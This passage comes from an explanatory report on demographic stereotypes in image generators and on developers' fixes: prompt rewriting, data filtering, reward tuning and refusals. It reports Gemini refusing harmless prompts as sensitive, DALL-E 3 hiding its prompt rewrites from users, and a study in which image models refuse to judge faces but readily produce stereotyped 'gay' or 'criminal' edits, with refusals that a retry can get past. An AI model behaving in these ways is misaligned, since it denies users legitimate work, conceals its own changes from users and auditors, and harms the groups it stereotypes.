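ENTIGEN's approach was worse than leaving the prompt unchanged, because it made between 77% and 93% of the people dark-skinned, depending on the job's status. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so words for dark skin have a stronger effect on the model. Separate prompts also brought the pictures closer to equal shares in Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL Turbo and DALL-E 2.

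The method works only if the model follows every prompt. If it drew women for only 54% of the prompts that asked for them, a list split evenly between men and women would produce about 27 women in 100 pictures rather than 50. Nizam and Davis also didn't check whether naming a skin tone changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings, so a list could balance who appears while adding new stereotypes in those details.

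## What did the developers' own fixes achieve?

The fixes OpenAI has described in most detail, apart from some changes to how it filtered training pictures, modified the prompts its image models received. These fixes put more varied people into many pictures and required no retraining. But they also altered some requests that needed no change, and they left the model's own defaults in place.

### Words added to DALL-E 2's prompts

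In July 2022 OpenAI announced that it would apply a new technique to DALL-E 2 "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied.

OpenAI did not publish the two percentages behind this ratio. Before the change, at most about 8% of users can have said the pictures showed diverse people, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100%. A rise from 2% to 24% would fit the ratio as well as a rise from 8% to 96%, so the figure doesn't show how diverse the pictures became.

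The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users worked it out with unfinished prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that a Twitter user named Andy Baio entered the prompt "a sign that spells", and DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The obvious explanation was that software had added a word to the end of the prompt and the image model had drawn it on the sign.

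Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A version of the prompt that asked for a stick figure in pixel art produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". These results were unlikely to be a coincidence, because DALL-E 2 rarely drew readable words that were not in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and a gender to under-specified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

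The software chose the words separately for each request, so the developers could aim for a proportion across many pictures. Adding a sentence about fairness to a single prompt can't do this. The software still had to detect which prompts needed the extra words, and Offert and Phan note that it added them to only some. That may be one reason Naik and Nushi found so few Black workers in DALL-E 2's pictures.

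Critics objected that the model had not changed. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster" in New Scientist, and Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI had fixed the user instead of the model. In The Daily Beast, Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, agreed that the bias was still in DALL-E but pointed out that the results were less biased than they would otherwise have been. Both points are consistent with the evidence.

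### A language model rewrites the request

For DALL-E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT turn vague requests into detailed descriptions before passing them to the image model, a step the company calls "grounding" the prompt. If a request didn't specify people's identities, ChatGPT was supposed to add them, and OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's standing instructions so that it would describe more diverse people.

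OpenAI also tried passing ChatGPT's description through a second language model. It scored each combination on how well the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted, including whether the software added gender and race to the right prompts and how varied the additions were. These are the scores:

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
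|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions but left out the second rewrite because the extra model added delay and complexity. The launched version scored 64.0, which was 3.2 points higher than the untuned one and about a fifth of the 16.3 points that the best combination gained. Even the old instructions with a second rewrite would have scored higher. OpenAI warns that the scores have meaning only relative to one another. They also appear to grade the text of prompts, so they don't show how the people in the pictures changed.

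Rewriting also caused a problem that OpenAI calls over-grounding, in which the software changes details the user gave or adds ones that don't belong. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. For example, a user who wanted an empty landscape might get a hiker whose ethnicity the software had specified.

Specifying one person's ethnicity in a prompt could also change how another person looked. OpenAI tested prompts for a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't mention her ethnicity. When it called him African, her apparent ethnicity didn't change. Software that adds an ethnicity to one person's description can therefore change how the others look in ways that are hard to predict.

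In March and April 2024, researchers writing for Brookings found that small differences in wording determined whether DALL-E 3's software added diversity to a user's prompt. The software changed "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group", but made no such change to "rich people". Even with the longer phrase, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a range of skin tones.

They also requested "a successful person" 20 times. A typical rewritten prompt added stereotyped details such as a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the skyline, but none of the 20 mentioned gender, ethnicity or age. The image model, left to choose these traits, also followed a stereotype, and all 20 people looked white, male and young.

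### Why Gemini drew the wrong people

In Google's Gemini app, a fix applied too widely. Google added image generation to the app in early February 2024 and paused pictures of people about three weeks later. Critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" over pictures that misrepresented the race of historical figures, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Brookings gives the example of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

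Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want everyone to have the same ethnicity.

According to Raghavan, two things went wrong. Google's tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts as sensitive. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced that picture.

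Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning changed the model, its instructions or users' prompts, any of which could have produced the soldiers. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't mention race, so a simple rule would treat it as under-specified, like "a firefighter". But the date and the army imply the soldiers' likely race, and a system needs historical information to recognise this. Brookings points out that location matters too, since realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should not show the same mix of people.

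Gemini began generating pictures of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better sets of test prompts, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and clear product principles. It gives no measurements for these changes, so readers can't tell from it how often Gemini still varied people when it shouldn't, or whether it had gone back to drawing mostly one kind of person.

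### How much accuracy diversity costs

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem with 756 test cases. Each case named a historical event, a group of participants, and the races or genders that took part. GPT-4o proposed the events and labeled the participants using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

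The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to depict each group of participants, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two additions. These were a request for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups) and the "irrespective of" sentence from Bansal and colleagues' earlier tests. The researchers then used the FairFace classifier to label the faces.

The table gives two measures for DALL-E 3. Accuracy is the share of all possible groups that each picture correctly included or left out. The surplus is the number of extra groups in a picture, as a percentage of all possible groups. The last two rows give the results of a remedy in which a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt.

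| Prompt | Accuracy, race | Accuracy, gender | Surplus, race | Surplus, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 78.4% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| "Diverse" | 56.6% | 71.7% | 28.4% | 21.3% |
| "Irrespective of" | 56.4% | 69.7% | 31.0% | 21.1% |
| "Diverse", with facts | 68.6% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| "Irrespective of", with facts | 69.5% | 79.3% | 14.4% | 0.9% |

The plain prompts already produced about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture, which is 19% of the seven groups. With the diversity phrases, the surplus rose to 2.0 and 2.2 groups, and accuracy fell by seven to nine percentage points.

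Wan and colleagues summarise the harm as a 181.66% increase in divergence from real diversity levels and an 11.03% fall in accuracy. The first figure is the average of DALL-E 3's four relative increases, which were 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases were larger mainly because the gender surplus started so low, so the average is a poor guide to how wrong a typical picture became.

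One row of the results may also contain a copying error. With the "diverse" phrase, the published gender figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion match to two decimal places on all four of the study's measures. The other phrase gave DALL-E 3 a similar gender surplus, so an error in that row would probably not change the conclusion.

DALL-E 3's pictures became more racially diverse in 54.7% of the cases, and accuracy fell in about two-thirds of those. Stable Diffusion's accuracy for race fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one added phrase and to 58.6% with the other. DALL-E 3 follows instructions more closely, which may be why the phrases reduced its accuracy more.

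DALL-E 3's API was probably already rewriting the plain prompts, so their low accuracy may not show how the model behaves without a fix. But Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rewrite prompts, was about equally inaccurate for race. Some of the errors may come from FairFace, since race labels are unreliable, but the results give no reason to think that a model without a diversity fix would depict history accurately.

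Looking up the historical facts first restored most of the lost accuracy for gender and raised accuracy for race above the level of the plain prompts. The comparison favours this remedy, because the researchers retrieved the facts from Wikipedia with the same search method they had used to create the correct answers. Still, it shows that software can request diversity and take history into account if it looks up the relevant facts first.

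OpenAI later tested prompts that should always produce the same kind of people, such as "the founding fathers". In March 2025 it reported that the people in the pictures matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with 4o image generation. It did not state how many prompts it used.

OpenAI's 92% is compatible with the much lower scores that Wan and colleagues gave DALL-E 3, because the tests differed. OpenAI chose cases with only one correct answer and added no phrase about diversity to the prompts. Wan and colleagues' test included events with mixed participants and required the right answer for every group. OpenAI's test also counted a picture as correct if "a stereotypical Indian person" looked as expected, so a model can score higher by producing a stereotype that the user asked for.

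The same OpenAI report found that 4o image generation drew more varied people than DALL-E 3 when prompts didn't specify race or gender. Together, the two results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between diversity and historical accuracy. Outsiders can't follow either trend further, because the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 include no test of historical accuracy.

### Do the fixes hide the bias?

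The historical errors support the complaint that diversity fixes distort pictures. Another complaint is that the fixes hide a bias that remains in the model. In spring 2024 Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, generated 8,700 pictures of German candidates for the European Parliament with DALL-E 3, Midjourney V6 and Stable Diffusion XL. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that programmers could read DALL-E's rewritten prompts through the API, but the normal interface did not show them.

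Some of the changes were large. A request in German for a picture of the politician Hannah Neumann giving a speech became a request in English for "a blonde female politician". A seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling became a description of a white man at dinner with colleagues of four other ethnicities. A user who saw only the pictures would not know that the software had chosen these details.

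Kayser-Bril nonetheless thought DALL-E's pictures were the most stereotyped of the three. All the generators tended to make female politicians young, white and thin, while the men were often in their fifties. He deliberately did not count the faces, so this is an impression from a large sample. When he asked the companies about their methods, OpenAI and Midjourney did not answer, and an adviser to Stability AI mentioned "a number of mitigations" without naming any.

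Hiding a fix matters most to people who need to know what the model does by itself, such as auditors and companies that build on it. Someone who wants one picture of a doctor may care more about the result than about which program chose the doctor's gender. Kayser-Bril describes one benefit to users. In mid-2023, researchers found that DALL-E could not draw a dark-skinned doctor treating light-skinned children, but a few months later it could. He suggests that rewriting prompts may be one way the companies increased diversity, but the cause of this improvement is unknown.

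Bias can also remain after researchers change the model itself. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) tested a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. A language model wrote prompts about people at work, one word at a time, without mentioning gender. At each step, a small classifier used the image model's internal activity to estimate whether the picture would show a man or a woman. The search kept the wordings that pushed this estimate furthest toward the chosen gender.

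For the male-leaning prompts found this way, 76% of the people in the retrained model's pictures were men, compared with 91% in the original model's. When the language model wrote prompts without this guidance, the shares were 59% for the retrained model and 69% for the original. Retraining therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. One neutral-sounding prompt, for a bespectacled scientist surrounded by beakers and complex equipment, produced only pictures of men.

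The standard prompts would not have revealed this. With them, the retrained model drew 49% men, close to an even split, but the original model was also close at 53%, probably because jobs that leaned male and jobs that leaned female cancelled out. The 76% is not typical of ordinary use either, since it came from a search for the worst prompts.

A rewriting step can also add bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) gave 1,024 prompts to eight image models, four of which use a language model to interpret the prompt. Those four followed prompts more closely, but their pictures were more demographically skewed on average than those from the other four, which included two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the language model caused the greater skew.

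In a more direct test, researchers removed the default system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the language model. Without it, the encoded versions of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" had weaker associations with gender, and gendered words appeared less often when the researchers turned the encodings back into text. An instruction written to improve picture quality can therefore make a neutral prompt more gendered before the image model starts. Urman and colleagues had found something similar for national clichés.

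Park and colleagues then replaced the fixed instructions with ones that the language model wrote for each prompt. The model first identified the likely stereotype, then wrote instructions to vary only the traits that the user had left open. "A female data engineer" stayed female, for example, but her ethnicity could vary. This reduced bias at every level of prompt complexity, and Qwen-Image's score on a general test of following prompts barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.874. The extra step required 5% more computing for Qwen-Image and 23% more for SANA 1.5, another of the models tested. These results suggest that a fix of this kind need not be slow, although OpenAI had left out its second rewriting model partly to avoid delay.

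### Refusing to judge a face but agreeing to redraw it

Refusals are another kind of fix, but a model that refuses one question may answer a closely related one. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with AI-generated faces. Shown one face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both models consistently refused, typically explaining that appearance can't reveal sexual orientation. Shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. These tests used 150 of the study's 1,002 faces.

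The researchers then asked each model to edit all 1,002 faces eight times, pairing each of four racial or ethnic labels with "gay" and with "straight". They told the models not to add other people, flags or symbols. GPT produced pictures for 6,120 of its 8,016 requests (76%), and Gemini refused only five of the same number.

GPT's refusals were also inconsistent. It could refuse a request and then accept the same one on another try, so the refusals offered little protection. The published figures count a request as refused only after five tries. GPT also treated groups differently, refusing "gay" more often than "straight", and Asian and Hispanic labels more often than Black or white ones.

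To find out whether the edits followed a pattern, Datta and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. When both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. The models had therefore made the two groups look consistently different. Skin and hair contributed most to the classifiers' decisions.

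The differences also affected what language models wrote about the pictures. When asked to invent a character from an edited face without its label, GPT and Gemini mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions, and sports such as soccer more often for the "straight" ones.

GPT refused requests to make someone look as if they had a criminal record even less often. Both models complied more than 97% of the time. One version of the prompt prohibited mugshots, signs and placards, but classifiers could still separate the "criminal" faces from the "innocent" ones with 77% accuracy for Gemini and 86% for GPT.

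These results are somewhat less surprising than they seem, because a request to make someone "look gay" assumes that gay people have a distinctive look, and a model that complies has to invent one. The fault is in complying with the request. The test doesn't show what either model draws when the prompt doesn't mention sexuality. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask people to judge the faces, so they measured how consistent the differences were but not how offensive viewers would find them.

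Requests to edit a face and requests to answer a question may fall under different rules. OpenAI's 2025 report stated that its image model should follow a user who specifies someone's attributes, even if the result is historically inaccurate. That rule could apply to edits, while a separate rule against guessing applies to answers. Datta and colleagues call refusal a possible "fig leaf" because it can make a system look safe while its pictures still contain the stereotype.

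### Where the fixes don't reach

A fix that rewrites prompts applies only where the rewriting software runs. Raghavan described the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying AI models, although it used one of them, Imagen 2, for its pictures. Pausing pictures of people in the app therefore did not change what Imagen 2 had learned.

Companies can also offer the same model with different protections, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and the API. Google goes further and lets programmers turn prompt rewriting off. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the tool is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. It returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so programmers can't see what it changed in longer prompts.

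Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers that store what the network learned, can send prompts straight to the model. Any diversity instruction that Stability AI added to its own website would not affect the pictures they make. Park and colleagues' method would also have no effect unless each operator installed it.

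## Why do the stereotypes survive retraining?

A new version of an image model is usually trained on the same kind of material as the old one, and ordinary training doesn't specify who should appear in its images. The best-supported explanation for the stereotypes is that web pictures and their captions link jobs and traits to particular groups, and each version learns those links again. The wording of captions also explains most of the exaggeration that researchers saw in early versions of Stable Diffusion. There is less evidence for other proposed causes, such as text encoders, safety filters and tuning on people's preferences, and most of it comes from experiments on open models.

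### Skewed pictures on the web

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined a public collection of about 400 million web images and captions, which is related to the larger collections used to train Stable Diffusion. The study's software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label. It labeled 42% of them as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. It labeled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group. More than half had no clear racial label.

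The links between words and people probably matter more than these totals. The researchers examined the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the whole collection, men's share of those pictures was 57% higher, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was roughly three times as high. White people's share was 22% lower. A model trained on such captions would likely draw a "thug" as Black and a "terrorist" as Middle Eastern, as Stable Diffusion did.

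To test whether the links carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues took a long list of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and calculated women's share of the pictures matching each word in the collection. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, kept up to 100 clear ones per word, and calculated women's share of those. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80 in both versions, so a linear fit to the shares in the collection accounts for about 64% of the variation between words in the generated pictures.

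This is strong evidence that the data shape which jobs and roles a model draws as male or female. But it doesn't mean that the data cause 64% of the bias. A correlation doesn't measure a shift toward one gender that applies equally to every word, and it can be high even if a model exaggerates every difference. The versions of Stable Diffusion had also trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

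Retraining on more of the same material doesn't help much. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, for example, were both trained on parts of LAION-5B, so they shared much of their data. Earlier audits cited by Girrbach and colleagues found more bias when LAION's collection grew from 400 million image-text pairs to two billion.

### Captions that mention only the exception

People who write captions tend to mention gender when it's unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that 68% of the captions for female mechanics in Stable Diffusion's training data stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

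Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of which show women. If captions follow those rates, about 14 of the pictures of women have a caption such as "female mechanic", and the other 6 just say "mechanic". Of the 80 pictures of men, 56 have the plain caption. Women therefore make up 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions don't state a gender. A user who types "a mechanic" is using the plain wording, so a model that had learned its data perfectly would draw women about 10% of the time. An auditor who compared that with the 20% in the whole collection would conclude that the model had halved women's share.

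Seshadri and colleagues measured how much of the apparent exaggeration comes from this mismatch. They used 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per occupation and prompt. If G is women's percentage of the generated pictures and T is their percentage of the training pictures, the amplification for a job is:

amplification = ∣G − 50∣ − ∣T − 50∣

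A positive result means the model's pictures are further from an even split than its training pictures. The researchers first compared the generated pictures with any training pictures whose captions named the job, then with pictures whose captions were more like the prompts. The table gives the averages for version 1.4, and those for version 1.5 were slightly lower.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
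|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

Matching the captions to the prompts therefore removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers instead used the training captions as prompts, the model produced nearly the same mix of people as in the training images. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that didn't state a gender.

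The remaining 4.35 points varied with the prompt. Only 1.11 points remained for "a photo of the face of" a worker, which could be chance, but 8.72 points remained for "a portrait photo of" a worker, so something else also made those pictures less balanced. The study left out jobs whose imbalance in the data was reversed in the pictures, so it tests only whether the model exaggerates imbalances.

A user who asks for a mechanic still gets a man nine times out of ten, and this explanation suggests why a better-trained network wouldn't fix that. Learning the captions more accurately would reproduce the same result. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, but they didn't test this.

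### What the text encoder contributes

Stable Diffusion's developers used a ready-made text encoder, CLIP, which had learned to match web images with captions before the image network was trained. If CLIP's encoding places "CEO" closer to men than to women, the image network receives a slanted description even when the prompt is neutral.

*LightFair* (2025), which proposes a repair for text encoders, compared how far the encoded prompt for each of 80 occupations was from the average encoding of pictures of men and from that of pictures of women. "CEO" was closer to the men and "nurse" closer to the women. In 500 pictures per occupation generated with Stable Diffusion, the larger the difference in distance, the more uneven the gender split.

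The link between CLIP's associations and the pictures is clear, but it has more than one possible explanation. CLIP and the image network both learned from web images and captions, so each could have picked up the same association separately. Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP's gender associations follow its training data about as closely as Stable Diffusion's pictures do. CLIP may therefore be another way the same skewed data influence the pictures.

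*LightFair* also concludes that the noise-predicting network amplifies the encoder's bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. For six occupations, the researchers compared the gap between encoded texts with the gap between encoded pictures. In CLIP, the typical distance between two texts can differ from the typical distance between two pictures, so a bigger gap between pictures doesn't necessarily mean a stronger bias.

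Developers also reuse encoders, which could carry old associations into new models. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), another proposed repair, works on FLUX.1-dev, a Black Forest Labs model that still uses an OpenAI CLIP encoder of the type found in Stable Diffusion 1.5, alongside a second encoder, T5. But the shared encoder can't be decisive, because FLUX drew mostly women when prompted for a surgeon, while Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 Large drew almost only men from identical prompts.

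### How guidance favours the typical picture

Guidance is a setting that makes pictures fit their prompts more closely. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the encoded prompt c and once without any prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε_guided = ε_θ(z_t, t) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

As before, z_t is the noisy latent and t is the step; w is the strength of the guidance. When w is 1, the formula gives the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Users normally choose a higher value because it makes the pictures look sharper and match the prompt better. The pictures also vary less, since the formula pushes each one towards whatever distinguishes pictures of an "engineer" from pictures in general.

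A simplified calculation shows how this could affect gender. Suppose that men and women are equally common in pictures made without a prompt, and that an unguided model draws women in 25% of its pictures of engineers. The word "engineer" then fits a man three times as well as a woman. If guidance of strength w raised that ratio to the power w, the odds of a man would be 3^w to 1:

| Guidance strength w | Odds of a man | Women's share |
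|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 0.4% |

Real models don't follow this rule exactly, because the software applies the formula to estimates of noise rather than to finished probabilities. The effect on gender also seems to be much smaller than the formula predicts. At a guidance strength of 5, the formula would cut the share of women in a job from 25% to almost zero, an amplification of more than 24 points, but Seshadri and colleagues found an average of 4.35 points after matching the captions. Some of the jobs in the study were already so lopsided that they had little room to get worse, but a very strong effect should still have shown up in the more mixed ones, if the study used guidance of ordinary strength.

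*FAIRT2V* (2026) makes a similar argument about video models. Guidance uses the same encoded prompt at every step, so any gender bias in the encoding acts repeatedly. To support this, the researchers encoded the names of 16 occupations and compared videos from neutral prompts with videos from prompts that stated a gender. This links the encoder to the videos but doesn't isolate the effect of guidance. A direct test would hold the model, prompts and seeds fixed and change only the guidance scale, w.

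### Filters that remove more women than men

Developers also change the data before training, and a filter aimed at one problem can worsen another. OpenAI described such a case in a post on preparing the training data for DALL-E 2. To keep the model from producing violent and sexual images, the company trained classifiers to find such images in the data and set them to remove anything doubtful. They removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule.

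OpenAI then trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on unfiltered data generated more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data generated almost only men.

The company suggested two reasons why its filters might have removed more images of women than of men. Web pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Caption counts were consistent with a greater loss of images of women, as filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

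These averages are too small to explain the CEO results by themselves. If equal numbers of captions had mentioned men and women before filtering, about 48% of those left would have mentioned women. The loss may have been larger among pictures of businesswomen, for example if the classifiers mistook stock photographs for sexual ones, but the company reported word counts only for the whole dataset. The company also gave no counts for the pictures of CEOs. The experiment is still better evidence of a cause than most comparisons between versions, because the two copies of the model differed only in their data.

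OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had removed most often. It trained another small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and used this weight:

weight = P(unfiltered ∣ picture) ÷ P(filtered ∣ picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the picture counts four times. After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. The model's pictures also became much more like those of the unfiltered copy.

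The correction removed only the bias that the filters had added. OpenAI aimed to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew too few female CEOs. The company called removing the original bias a difficult social and technical task and left it outside the scope of its work.

Stability AI filtered adult content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the same thing could have happened there. The audits can't show whether it did, because several other parts also changed in that release and the shift in gender balance was small.

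### Scores for beauty and taste

Some developers also choose training pictures using a program that rates how attractive they are. The program behind the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, on which Stability AI trained its earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, scores each picture out of 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of pictures that scored at least 6.5 with those in the whole dataset of about 1.2 billion pictures. Captions that mentioned women were more common than expected among the high scorers, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The captions of the roughly 625,000 high-scoring pictures used "woman" or "women" 15,706 times and "gay" or "gays" 102 times, and never used "non-binary".

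Taylor and colleagues traced these preferences to a small group of people. About 60% of the pictures used to train the program came from an English-language photography competition site. Volunteers interested in AI rated the rest, and in one collection the 50 most active raters supplied 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder chose the final design and data mix partly by his own taste.

OpenAI's safety filters removed images of women, whereas aesthetic scoring favours them. The scoring is therefore a poor explanation for why models depict engineers and judges as men. It might help explain why some portrait prompts produce mostly young women, though nobody has tested this. Captions don't reliably show who is in a picture, because people rarely write "white" or "man" when they consider it obvious. The cutoff of 6.5 is also much stricter than the dataset's minimum of 4.5, so the effect on Stable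 Diffusion's training may have been weaker.

After the main training, many developers tune a model on human preferences, usually with a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pictures to predict which ones people will like. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what optimizing for a reward model's score does to pictures. They started with noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the image model.

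| Reward model | Non-white people who looked white afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who already looked white almost always stayed white. These results are averages over three fast image models, including two from Stability AI. When the researchers adjusted the starting noise to lower the score instead, people who weren't white mostly stayed non-white, so the direction of the scoring mattered. This addresses the objection that almost any change might have sent the picture back to the model's default, since the researchers had to search for the unusual starting noise.

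Given matched pictures of men and women, the reward models also tended to score men higher in jobs that are mostly male in real life and women higher in jobs that are mostly female. They scored men higher in a number of mostly female jobs too, but didn't score women higher in mostly male ones. Another model, PickScore, made pictures more sexual. The share that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

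A narrower test in Xu (2026), *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, gave a more reassuring result. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in 210 photographs of real faces, in small steps. Two of the four scoring programs, LAION's and PickScore, gave their highest scores near the original skin tone and lower scores in both directions. Changing the background's lightness instead lowered the scores by about as much. These two programs seem to penalise altered pictures more than they favour a particular skin tone.

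By contrast, when Xu used a version of HPS to pick the best of four versions of a photograph, it tended to pick lighter skin, but the shift was only about a sixth of one step on the Fitzpatrick scale. Xu's test didn't change the shape of the face or the hair, so it doesn't contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues, who compared people of different apparent races. It is a reason not to rely on tests of generated faces alone, because LAION's program strongly favoured darker skin in those tests, but that preference disappeared with the photographs.

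The experiments described so far either adjusted noise or scored existing pictures. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) instead retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on HPS. They generated 5,000 pictures after each of three rounds of training. The faces became more attractive, according to a separate program, and noticeably younger and more female.

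The stereotypes may come from people's own choices. In a survey by Mannering and colleagues, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when they were asked about image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

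Optimizing for a score made people more female in this study, while ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men in the test by Abdel Magid and colleagues. The studies used different reward models and methods, and one used prompts about faces while the other used prompts about people in jobs, which may explain the opposite results. Preference tuning can change who appears in images, but the direction of the change depends on what a developer tunes for. OpenAI and Midjourney haven't published enough about their tuning to show which way it shifts their models.

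### Generated pictures as training data

Another proposed cause is that developers train new versions on generated pictures that people have posted online, so the next version learns the previous version's stereotypes as well as those already on the web.

Suppose that women appear in 25% of the web's pictures of engineers but in only 10% of those an image model generates. If generated pictures came to make up a quarter of the total, women's share would fall to about 21%. The fall would be larger in later rounds only if each new model again exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no exaggeration when prompts matched training captions, but more when prompts were short. The strength of this feedback loop would therefore depend partly on the captions that accompany the generated pictures.

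Generated pictures have been used in developing these models. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI's description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lists synthetic data among its training material but doesn't give the amount or source. An early version of Stable Diffusion also produced about a third of the pictures used to train LAION's aesthetic scoring program.

Training on generated pictures can't have started the stereotypes, because the models of 2022 had them before such pictures were common online. It can also reduce stereotypes. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes earlier researchers who tuned Stable Diffusion on generated pictures that they had deliberately balanced. The effect depends on who selects the pictures, and the companies haven't disclosed enough to estimate it for any current model.

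### What repairs reveal about the causes

If changing one part of a model makes its pictures more balanced, that part may have caused the imbalance, or the change may compensate for a fault somewhere else. For example, adding "female" to a prompt produces more women, even though the missing word didn't cause the stereotype.

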